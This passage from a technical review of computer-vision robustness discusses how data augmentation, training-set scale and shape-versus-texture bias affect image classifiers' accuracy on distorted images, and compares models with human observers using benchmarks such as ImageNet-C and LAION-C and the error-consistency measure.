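But the explanation failed a further test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If only frequency content mattered, this should have helped with fog. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe, although the network did become less sensitive to individual low-frequency patterns. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in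 photographs.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) also found that frequency preferences explain only part of robustness, though it tested adversarial images and not ordinary distortions. Networks made to rely much more on low frequencies became only modestly more robust. Networks trained with guidance from brain recordings gained robustness with much smaller shifts in frequency preference.

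If noise training helps at one end of the frequency range and harms at the other, more varied training should help. AutoAugment is a mixture of image changes chosen to improve ordinary test accuracy. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, training with the rest gave an average accuracy of 86% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83% for training with Gaussian noise and 77% for ordinary training.

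The difference in mCE was much larger: 64% for AutoAugment and 98% for Gaussian noise, using the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Because mCE averages ratios of error rates, it rises sharply when a network does worse on distortions where the baseline makes few errors. Training on Gaussian noise cut the error on shot noise to about a quarter of the baseline's but nearly tripled the error on fog.

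How well a network handles a distortion left out of training depends on how similar the remaining distortions are to it. Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed on the one distortion left out of training. The results in the last column of the table differ because Yin and colleagues' networks had usually seen something close to the test distortion. When they left out shot noise, for example, the training set still contained speckle and impulse noise.

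### Similarity between training and test distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed that data augmentation helps largely to the extent that the altered training images resemble the distorted test images. In a small experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying altered copies of a photograph, then tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes to the copies helped but colour changes did not, apparently because overlaying shifted copies produces something like a blur. A network may therefore have trained on something similar to the test distortion even when that distortion was excluded from training.

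To measure similarity, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained without the augmentations under study. For an image change t, they recorded how much the layer's output moved, averaged over a sample of images:

f(t) = average over images x of [output for t(x) − output for x]

Two changes are similar if they move the output by similar amounts in similar directions. The minimal sample distance between a training method and a test distortion is then

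MSD = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over the sampled augmentations a

where c ranges over random versions of the test distortion. The measure takes the closest augmentation and ignores the rest. If 99 sampled augmentations are at distance 10 from the test distortion and one is at distance 1, the MSD is 1. Mintun and colleagues chose this measure after training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero. They expected this because networks can often memorise rare examples, which fits Feldman's account.

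They then took nine basic image changes and trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations. For 12 of the 15 distortions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and test error was above 0.6, so networks trained on changes closer to the test distortion usually made fewer errors. MSD also revealed similarities that the distortions' names don't suggest. For instance, glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels at random, behaved more like noise than like blur.

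If similarity to the benchmark explains the success of a training method, the method should do worse on unfamiliar distortions. To test this, the team made 30 new distortions and chose the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar distortions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on dissimilar distortions |
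|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix (mixed chains of image changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

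On the new distortions, Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage, AugMix kept more than half, and the adversarial noise method of Rusak and colleagues kept about 40%. The adversarial noise method nearly halved the error on one new kind of noise, from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised the error on a checkerboard pattern from 49.4% to 56.9%. Models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new distortions were probably not harder in general.

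These results support both sides of the earlier dispute. Training on noisy images helps with many distortions absent from training, but much of the improvement on ImageNet-C comes from distortions that resemble noise. Methods that used a wider range of image changes tended to keep more of their advantage, perhaps because at least one change was likely to resemble a new distortion. Adding dissimilar changes did little harm as long as a similar one was present.

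Similarity measured by MSD does not explain every case. MSD predicted error poorly for brightness, and for AutoAugment on fog. One new kind of noise was also far from impulse noise by this measure, although the two are conceptually similar and every augmentation method reduced error on the new noise. Training on images repainted in the styles of artworks, a method from research on shape and texture, also improved accuracy, even though these images look unlike any of the test distortions.

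### Recent tests of transfer

Newer methods score much higher, but many of the experiments do not test transfer to distortions that differ from those used in training. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) trained vision transformers that reached about 82% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with 90% of each image masked. Its tests of transfer to other image collections used the same type of distortion as training.

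Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, tested transfer more directly. Their method takes a trained network and maps the image regions that contribute most to each class score. It then trains the network to produce the same map for a distorted image as for the clean original, alternating this with ordinary training on both images. They did this separately for each of 15 distortions and report that training on one distortion rarely made the network worse on others.

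So the losses that Yin and colleagues found are not inevitable. But avoiding those losses doesn't show that training on one distortion protects against another. The paper's main benchmark scores are also weak evidence of transfer, because they come from 15 separate networks, each trained on the distortion used to test it. The competing methods each used a single network for all 15 distortions.

Researchers still choose combinations of training images largely by experiment. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by applying artistic styles to computer-generated images. The stylized images combined well with some standard augmentation methods but not with others. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) compared several ways of distorting training images and found that contrast changes with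 added noise best balanced simplicity and effectiveness. The frequency account would support this pairing, since contrast changes and noise affect opposite ends of the frequency range, but the choice was based on comparing results.

### Which distortions a network treats as alike

No theory yet predicts which distortions a network will treat as alike. Human perception is a poor guide, since uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look similar to people, but training on one didn't help the networks of Geirhos and colleagues (2018) with the other. Differences in frequency content can't explain this, because both kinds of noise change each pixel independently and so are spread across the whole frequency range. The frequency account therefore predicts that training on one helps with the other. That was roughly right for Gaussian and impulse noise in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, but wrong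 for the stronger noise in the 2018 experiments. The account doesn't specify how strong the noise must be for the benefit to disappear.

Researchers can calculate MSD before training on a new augmentation, so it helps them choose between methods. But it requires an already trained network and samples of the test distortion, so it measures similarity without explaining it. It also ranks training methods without predicting their error rates.

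Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, write that there is still no general theory of why augmentation improves robustness. They propose that augmentation leads training to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and from this they derive a bound on error under distribution shift. Their framework is meant to cover many kinds of shift. But flatness is a single property of a trained network, so it can't by itself explain why the same network improves on one distortion and gets worse on another.

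The groups depend on what the network has learned, as Feldman's subpopulations do. A network trained on ordinary photographs may represent two kinds of noise similarly, but further training on one of them can change how it represents the other.

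## New distortions shown to web-scale models and to people

The training data of web-scale models includes plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, so a distortion has to be much stranger than these to be new to the models. Showing people the same images also helps, because if they fail too, the distortion may have removed the information anyone would need to recognise the object.

### Larger training sets and the gap with people

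Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets used the distortions from the 2018 experiment. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, images reduced to their edges, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers. The procedure was the same as in 2018, with each image shown for 200 milliseconds, except that several people saw the same images, so the team could compare individual mistakes as well as accuracy.

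The best models were more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets, but people were still more accurate on five of them: sketches, silhouettes, edges, images with conflicting shape and texture, and low-pass filtered images.

Training set size had the largest effect. Convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a vision transformer trained on about one million. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin.

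Other changes in training helped less. Self-supervised training, which uses images without labels, made little difference. Three self-supervised networks did unusually well on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, but so did ordinary networks trained with the same data augmentation. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to fool it, made networks worse at random distortions.

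A larger training set usually contains more kinds of image. Geirhos and colleagues thought that CLIP had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast pictures in training, but few with the more artificial distortions they tested. Their results therefore can't show whether a model did well because it can handle new distortions in general or because it had already seen the ones in the test.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

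Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to compare the mistakes of networks and people. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on this share of images:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

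Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement that actually occurs:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It equals 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts.

Suppose a person and a model each mislabel 5 images out of 100. If their mistakes were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. If they are both wrong on 2 of the images, they are both right on 92, so they agree on 94% and κ = (0.94 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.37. If they share no mistakes, they still agree on 90% of the images, but κ is −0.05.

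A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose a person mislabels 20 of 100 images and a model mislabels 5. Even if the person also mislabels all 5 of the model's, the two are both right or both wrong on only 85 images, and κ is 0.35. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore have a low κ with them, however it recognises objects.

Mixing easy and hard images raises κ instead. Suppose two observers each classify 90% of the easy images and 10% of the hard ones correctly, with unrelated mistakes within each group. If half the images are easy, each observer is right 50% of the time, and their expected agreement is also 50%. But they actually agree on 82% of the images, so κ is 0.64. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating κ separately for each distortion and severity before averaging.

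People's mistakes resembled other people's much more than they resembled the models'. The models mostly failed on the same images as one another, even when their designs and training methods differed. Shared training data may be the reason. Two copies of one network trained on very different images agreed less than two different networks trained on the same images.

On the five sets where people outperformed the models, the more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes, but on the other twelve they did not. This contrast could be partly arithmetic, since the upper limit on κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls once it exceeds theirs.

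*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that this line of work had reported no confidence intervals, although each comparison typically involved only four to six people. Small differences in κ between models may therefore be due to chance.

### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues designed the LAION-C test to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. When they searched LAION-400M for the distortions in ImageNet-C, they easily found similar pictures. They therefore made six more artificial distortions:

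- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways, misaligns the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

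Li and colleagues sorted photographs from ImageNet's validation set into 16 broad categories and applied each distortion at five severities, producing more than 130,000 images. The strongest settings were meant to reduce either people or a medium-sized vision transformer to guessing. They tested 58 vision models, along with the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the 2021 study, and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

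The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers. ViT-H is a vision transformer trained first on LAION images and captions with CLIP's method, then on ImageNet. The last column shows ViT-H's accuracy after further training on the six distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | ViT-H | ViT-H trained on the distortions |
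|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

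The best models scored far higher than the best person on Geometric Shapes, Stickers and Luminance Checkerboard. They roughly matched the best person on Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines images. On Mosaic, the best person scored higher than any model in the paper's detailed results. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9% across the six distortions, while the average person scored 47.0% and EVA scored 67.5%.

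Comparing the best person with the best model somewhat favours the models. Each person apparently worked on only two distortions, so the best person on each distortion came from a group of about six, while the best model came from a group of 58. But EVA-02 also beat the average person on all six distortions, so the difference in group size can't explain the whole result.

For the last column, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H on about 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. Its accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines images rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images therefore contained enough information to identify most objects, but the original model did not use it. Like the specialised networks of 2018, the retrained model was tested on kinds of distortion it had seen in training.

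### Were the distortions new, and what did the models recognise?

The evidence that web-scale models had not seen these distortions is indirect. Models scored lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. Li and colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ overall in a network's representation. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

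A measure of the overall distance between training images and distorted test images could miss a small number of similar training images, and Mintun and colleagues found that a small number can be enough to improve a model's accuracy on a distortion. If one in 100,000 images in LAION-400M were a photographic mosaic, the dataset would contain 4,000 of them. The Glitched distortion was inspired by a publicly available program, so similar images probably exist online.

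Some training methods also resemble the test. In masked image modelling, a network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to predict what is missing. Li and colleagues suggest that this training could explain why models such as EVA perform well on covered objects. But BEiT-v2, which was also trained this way, scored 43.8% on Stickers and only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, where guessing would score 6.25%. Li and colleagues have not established why particular models fail on particular distortions.

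A model can name an object correctly without recognising it. Stickers covered about 66% of the object at the mildest severity and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used the visible background to name some of these objects. Using the background is easier with 16 broad categories than with 1,000 narrow ones, because a patch of water makes "fish" or "boat" more likely. Training on ImageNet also gives models more exposure to its typical backgrounds than the human participants had.

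Error consistency (κ) between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reach high accuracy by different strategies from people. κ is weak evidence for this, though they may be right. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA's accuracy was 97.2% and the average person's was 53.1%, which limits κ to about 0.06 even if people also fail on every image that EVA gets wrong. Each image also had only one human answer, so there is no measure of how well people agreed with one another.

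*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on identifying the type and severity of a distortion from four options. The best model scored 61.9%. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% individually and reached 65.7% by majority vote. The test does not measure whether a model can recognise an object despite the distortion, so a model could score badly and still recognise a bird in a noisy photograph.

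### Objects in unusual poses

Success on LAION-C may not extend to other kinds of unfamiliar image. Turning an object in three dimensions changes which parts are visible and how they are arranged in the image. Abbas and Deny, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), rendered 17 computer-modelled objects at many angles and tested 38 networks. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than for upright objects. Networks with very large training sets generally did better, and Noisy Student had the smallest drop. It had been trained on rotated photographs and recognized them very well, but it was less reliable when the object itself was turned.

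They also changed the size of the rotated objects. For most networks, accuracy on the combined change was close to the product of the accuracies on each change alone. By this rule, a network that scores 80% on rotated objects and 80% on resized ones would score about 64% on objects that are both. Testing one distortion at a time could therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people as well as models. They showed objects without backgrounds and asked each observer to choose between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

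| Observer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

SWAG, one of the five vision networks, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images but scored only 70.1% on unusual poses. Web-scale training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will match people on every unfamiliar kind of image.

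The choice of images somewhat exaggerates the gap between networks and people. Nearly half of the rotated images were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled them. On the rest, the five vision networks averaged 80.0% accuracy, while people with unlimited time were almost always right.

The results also show that viewing time matters. People in the 2021 study saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and Ollikka and colleagues argue that this made models look better by comparison. This objection applies less to LAION-C, where people had 2.5 seconds. Even at 40 milliseconds, when people were about as accurate as the vision networks, the two made different mistakes. For example, the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its legs, while most people recognised it.

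Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6% on unusual poses, well above GPT-4o, which shows that neural networks can handle these poses. But Google hasn't published Gemini's training data, so nobody outside the company can check how unfamiliar the poses were to the model. Gemini averaged only 50.2% on LAION-C, below GPT-4o's 54.1%, so robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness in general. These vision-language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would do.

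### Mild and severe distortions

The severity settings of different distortions have no common scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore reanalysed the 2021 data, grading each distortion by how hard it was for people. They converted each accuracy p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0% or 100%, and calculated

Δ = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

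Suppose the logit of people's accuracy on undistorted images averages 3, or about 95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If noise lowers the average to 1, or about 73%, then Δ = (1 − 3)/0.5 = −4. A blur setting with the same Δ counts as equally severe. Xu and colleagues call this a scale of out-of-distribution images, but it measures how hard the images are for people, not how far they are from any model's training set.

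The distortions fell into four groups: almost harmless, mild, severe, and so extreme that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the extreme group because people's mistakes have no meaningful pattern when they are all guessing. For the mild and severe groups, they measured how closely each model's mistakes matched people's, using both κ and how often two observers chose the same wrong category. They then divided the result by the agreement among people, a baseline that LAION-C lacks.

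Vision-language models such as CLIP resembled people fairly closely on both mild and severe distortions. On mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On severe distortions, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero for noise and heavy blur. Averaging over all severities would hide this reversal. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. Xu and colleagues caution that differences in training, as well as architecture, may explain the rankings.

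### The direction of mistakes

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't show whether a model mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) measured the breadth and strength of such imbalances. Breadth is the share of category pairs in which the two error rates differ, and strength is the average size of the difference in those pairs. If a model labels 10% of cats "dog" and 4% of dogs "cat", the difference is 6 percentage points.

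In data from the 2018 experiment, people had imbalances in more category pairs than the networks did (71% versus 54%), but the networks' imbalances were larger, averaging 14.1 percentage points versus 4.2. The networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories, such as "bottle" for ResNet-152 under strong noise, but these categories changed with the distortion.

Training on distorted images had mixed effects. Networks that specialised in one distortion and networks trained on mixtures of noise had much weaker imbalances, averaging 3.0 and 2.5 points, but the imbalances covered only 50% and 58% of pairs. A third group kept strong imbalances, averaging at least 12 points.

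The same contrast with people appeared in 15 newer models, including CLIP and others that are among the most human-like by error consistency. So a model can fail on many of the same images as people but choose different wrong answers.

Caglar and colleagues also linked these imbalances to how gracefully a system's performance declines, but in the real data, differences in accuracy explained most of that link. Breadth also depends on the number of answers collected, because a single extra answer in one direction makes a pair count as unbalanced. The comparison covers only 16 categories because no matching human data exists for larger sets.

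## Pictures whose shape and texture disagree

A network that recognised cats mainly by their fur would have trouble with both noisy photographs and sketches. Noise disrupts the fine pattern of the fur but often leaves the cat's outline visible, and a pencil sketch may omit the fur altogether. Someone who recognised cats by their outline could cope with both. Reliance on texture could therefore explain failures on both distorted images and renditions, which otherwise look unrelated. This could be tested by training a network to rely more on shape, which should make it more accurate on both.

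### The cue-conflict experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) begins by comparing people with four convolutional networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and on images reduced to their edges. The networks did much worse than people, as the texture explanation predicts. But silhouettes and edges look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks might have failed only because the images were unfamiliar.

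To reduce this problem, the team used a method called style transfer to make more natural-looking pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. The method starts from two images, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. A trained network produces two descriptions of each image. One records where each visual feature appears, and the other records which features tend to occur together, regardless of position. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its first description resembles the cat's and its second resembles the elephant skin's. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled grey surface.

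The originals were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories. For man-made objects, the texture was usually many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. The team kept only originals that all four networks classified correctly. They combined every shape category with every texture category five times, which gave 1,280 pictures. The analysis excluded the 80 whose shape and texture categories matched. Ten people viewed each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on the category they saw. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

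Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network assigns two of ten pictures to the shape's category, six to the texture's and two to neither, its shape bias is 2/(2 + 6) = 25%. The last two pictures don't count, so a network can have a high shape bias and still recognise few shapes.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three guesses. Another group of people, told to ignore shape and name the texture, still gave many shape answers.

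Texture may be enough to do well on ImageNet. BagNets are networks that classify an image using only small patches of it, ignoring how the patches are arranged. A BagNet using 9 × 9 pixel patches ranked the correct class in its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues then used a faster form of style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The objects kept their shapes, but their textures no longer helped much in identifying their class. Even after training on these images, the 9-pixel BagNet scored only 10.0% on them by the same five-guess measure. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0% and had a shape bias of 81%.

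This network was also more accurate than the ordinary one on almost every distortion they tested from the 2018 experiment, apart from blur. It had trained on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues credited its reliance on shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. The results on ImageNet-C were less clear. The last four columns show corruption error relative to AlexNet, where lower is better:

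| ResNet-50's training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Mean over 15 distortions | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 56.6 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 90.9 | 79.0 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 80.5 | 57.8 |

Training only on stylised images helped with noise but did not lower the mean error, partly because the network became worse at ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image lowered the mean error by 7.4 points. But stylised training both makes texture less useful and exposes the network to a much greater variety of images, and that variety could improve robustness by itself.

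Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects using edge maps, which show an object's contours without any texture. They trained small ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. Apart from the one trained only on ordinary photographs, each network trained first on special images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks ended up with about 87% accuracy on undistorted photographs, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain the results. The shape-bias column below applies the standard formula to their counts:

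| Special training images | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

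Training on edge maps quadrupled how often the classifier answered by shape, but slightly lowered its accuracy on distorted images. Training on the blended images produced far fewer shape answers and the highest accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that shape bias is mostly a by-product of stylised training, and that the variety of styles improves robustness.

They ranked networks mainly by the number of shape answers. The standard formula reverses one of their comparisons, because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers and so has a higher shape bias than the one trained on edge maps. Their conclusion still holds under that formula, since edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% without improving robustness, and the most robust network had a shape bias of only 63%. The test used only 100 pictures, but the team found much the same pattern with 200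 classes and with three other network designs.

Stylising photographs with textures from other photographs worked nearly as well as using textures from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training images should vary widely in appearance while staying close to natural photographs, but they don't say how close. Their results undermine the idea that classifiers become robust to noise and blur by relying on shape, though the experiments didn't include sketches.

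### Removing one cue at a time

A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue decides the answer when both are present, but not which cue the network needs to recognise an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise this objection and three others about the pictures and the procedure. The texture also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair. It covers the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. And people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

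Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from similar everyday categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced texture, and converting the image to greyscale removed colour. The twenty participants chose from written category names instead of icons.

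The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly but only about 26.3% of the photographs shuffled on the finer grid, so it kept 26.3/95.4, or about 28%, of its accuracy.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
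| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed when the pieces of an image were shuffled, although each piece kept its texture. This suggests that the network did not recognise objects by texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The modern training procedure used more varied image changes, stronger regularisation and a longer schedule.

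The numbers are weaker evidence about which cue matters most, because the alterations weren't equally strong. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of its shape. A network could lose less accuracy from smoothing only because more of the cue remained. Shuffling also creates sharp borders between the pieces, and these unfamiliar edges may cause some of the lost accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely and leaves the others intact.

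Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. In the cue-conflict experiment, a crowd of bottles counted as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a recognisable shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of one small bottle local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on small details and makes limited use of how those details are arranged.

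The original experiment's finding still holds: when the cues conflict, ordinary ImageNet-trained networks usually follow the texture, and people follow the shape. The later results also support the view that texture matters more to the networks than to people, since reducing it lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and barely affected people's. The broader claim that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture is now doubtful. The idea that convolutional networks are inherently texture-biased is wrong, but Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected it, writing that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

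Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

### How ordinary training favours texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. In one test, they used large letters made of small copies of another letter and trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letters than for the small ones.

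"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" traced much of the texture bias to a standard form of data augmentation, in which each training image is a random crop that may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of a cat often contains plenty of fur but only a fragment of the outline. Always using the centre of the photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

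Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect. With random crops still in place, adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised shape bias to 36.1% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.9%. Requiring every crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph, altering more of the images and training three times as long raised shape bias to 62.2% but lowered accuracy to 71.1%. Shape bias is a poor guide to performance on sketches too. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 28.1% with colour distortion alone but reached only 30.5% with all the changes, even though shape bias more than doubled in between.

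Changing the network's design had less effect. Replacing every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that vision transformers use, left shape bias at about 20%. Of three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system, the one that best matched brain recordings also had a shape bias of 20%.

Networks that give texture answers still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and recovered the shape category of 77.9% of conflicting pictures, compared with 65.6% for the texture category. AlexNet's later layers lost some of the shape information. Mummadi and colleagues froze a trained network's filters and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and adjusting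 them on stylised images doubled the number of shape answers. The network had apparently learned useful features from ordinary photographs but gave them little weight.

### Training that imitates a child's developing sight

Babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, whereas networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gradually changed the training images to imitate how human sight develops from birth to age 25. They set the blur, colour and contrast using published measurements of people at different ages.

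For contrast, a program takes each image's Fourier transform and removes the wave patterns whose power is below a threshold:

threshold at age t = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

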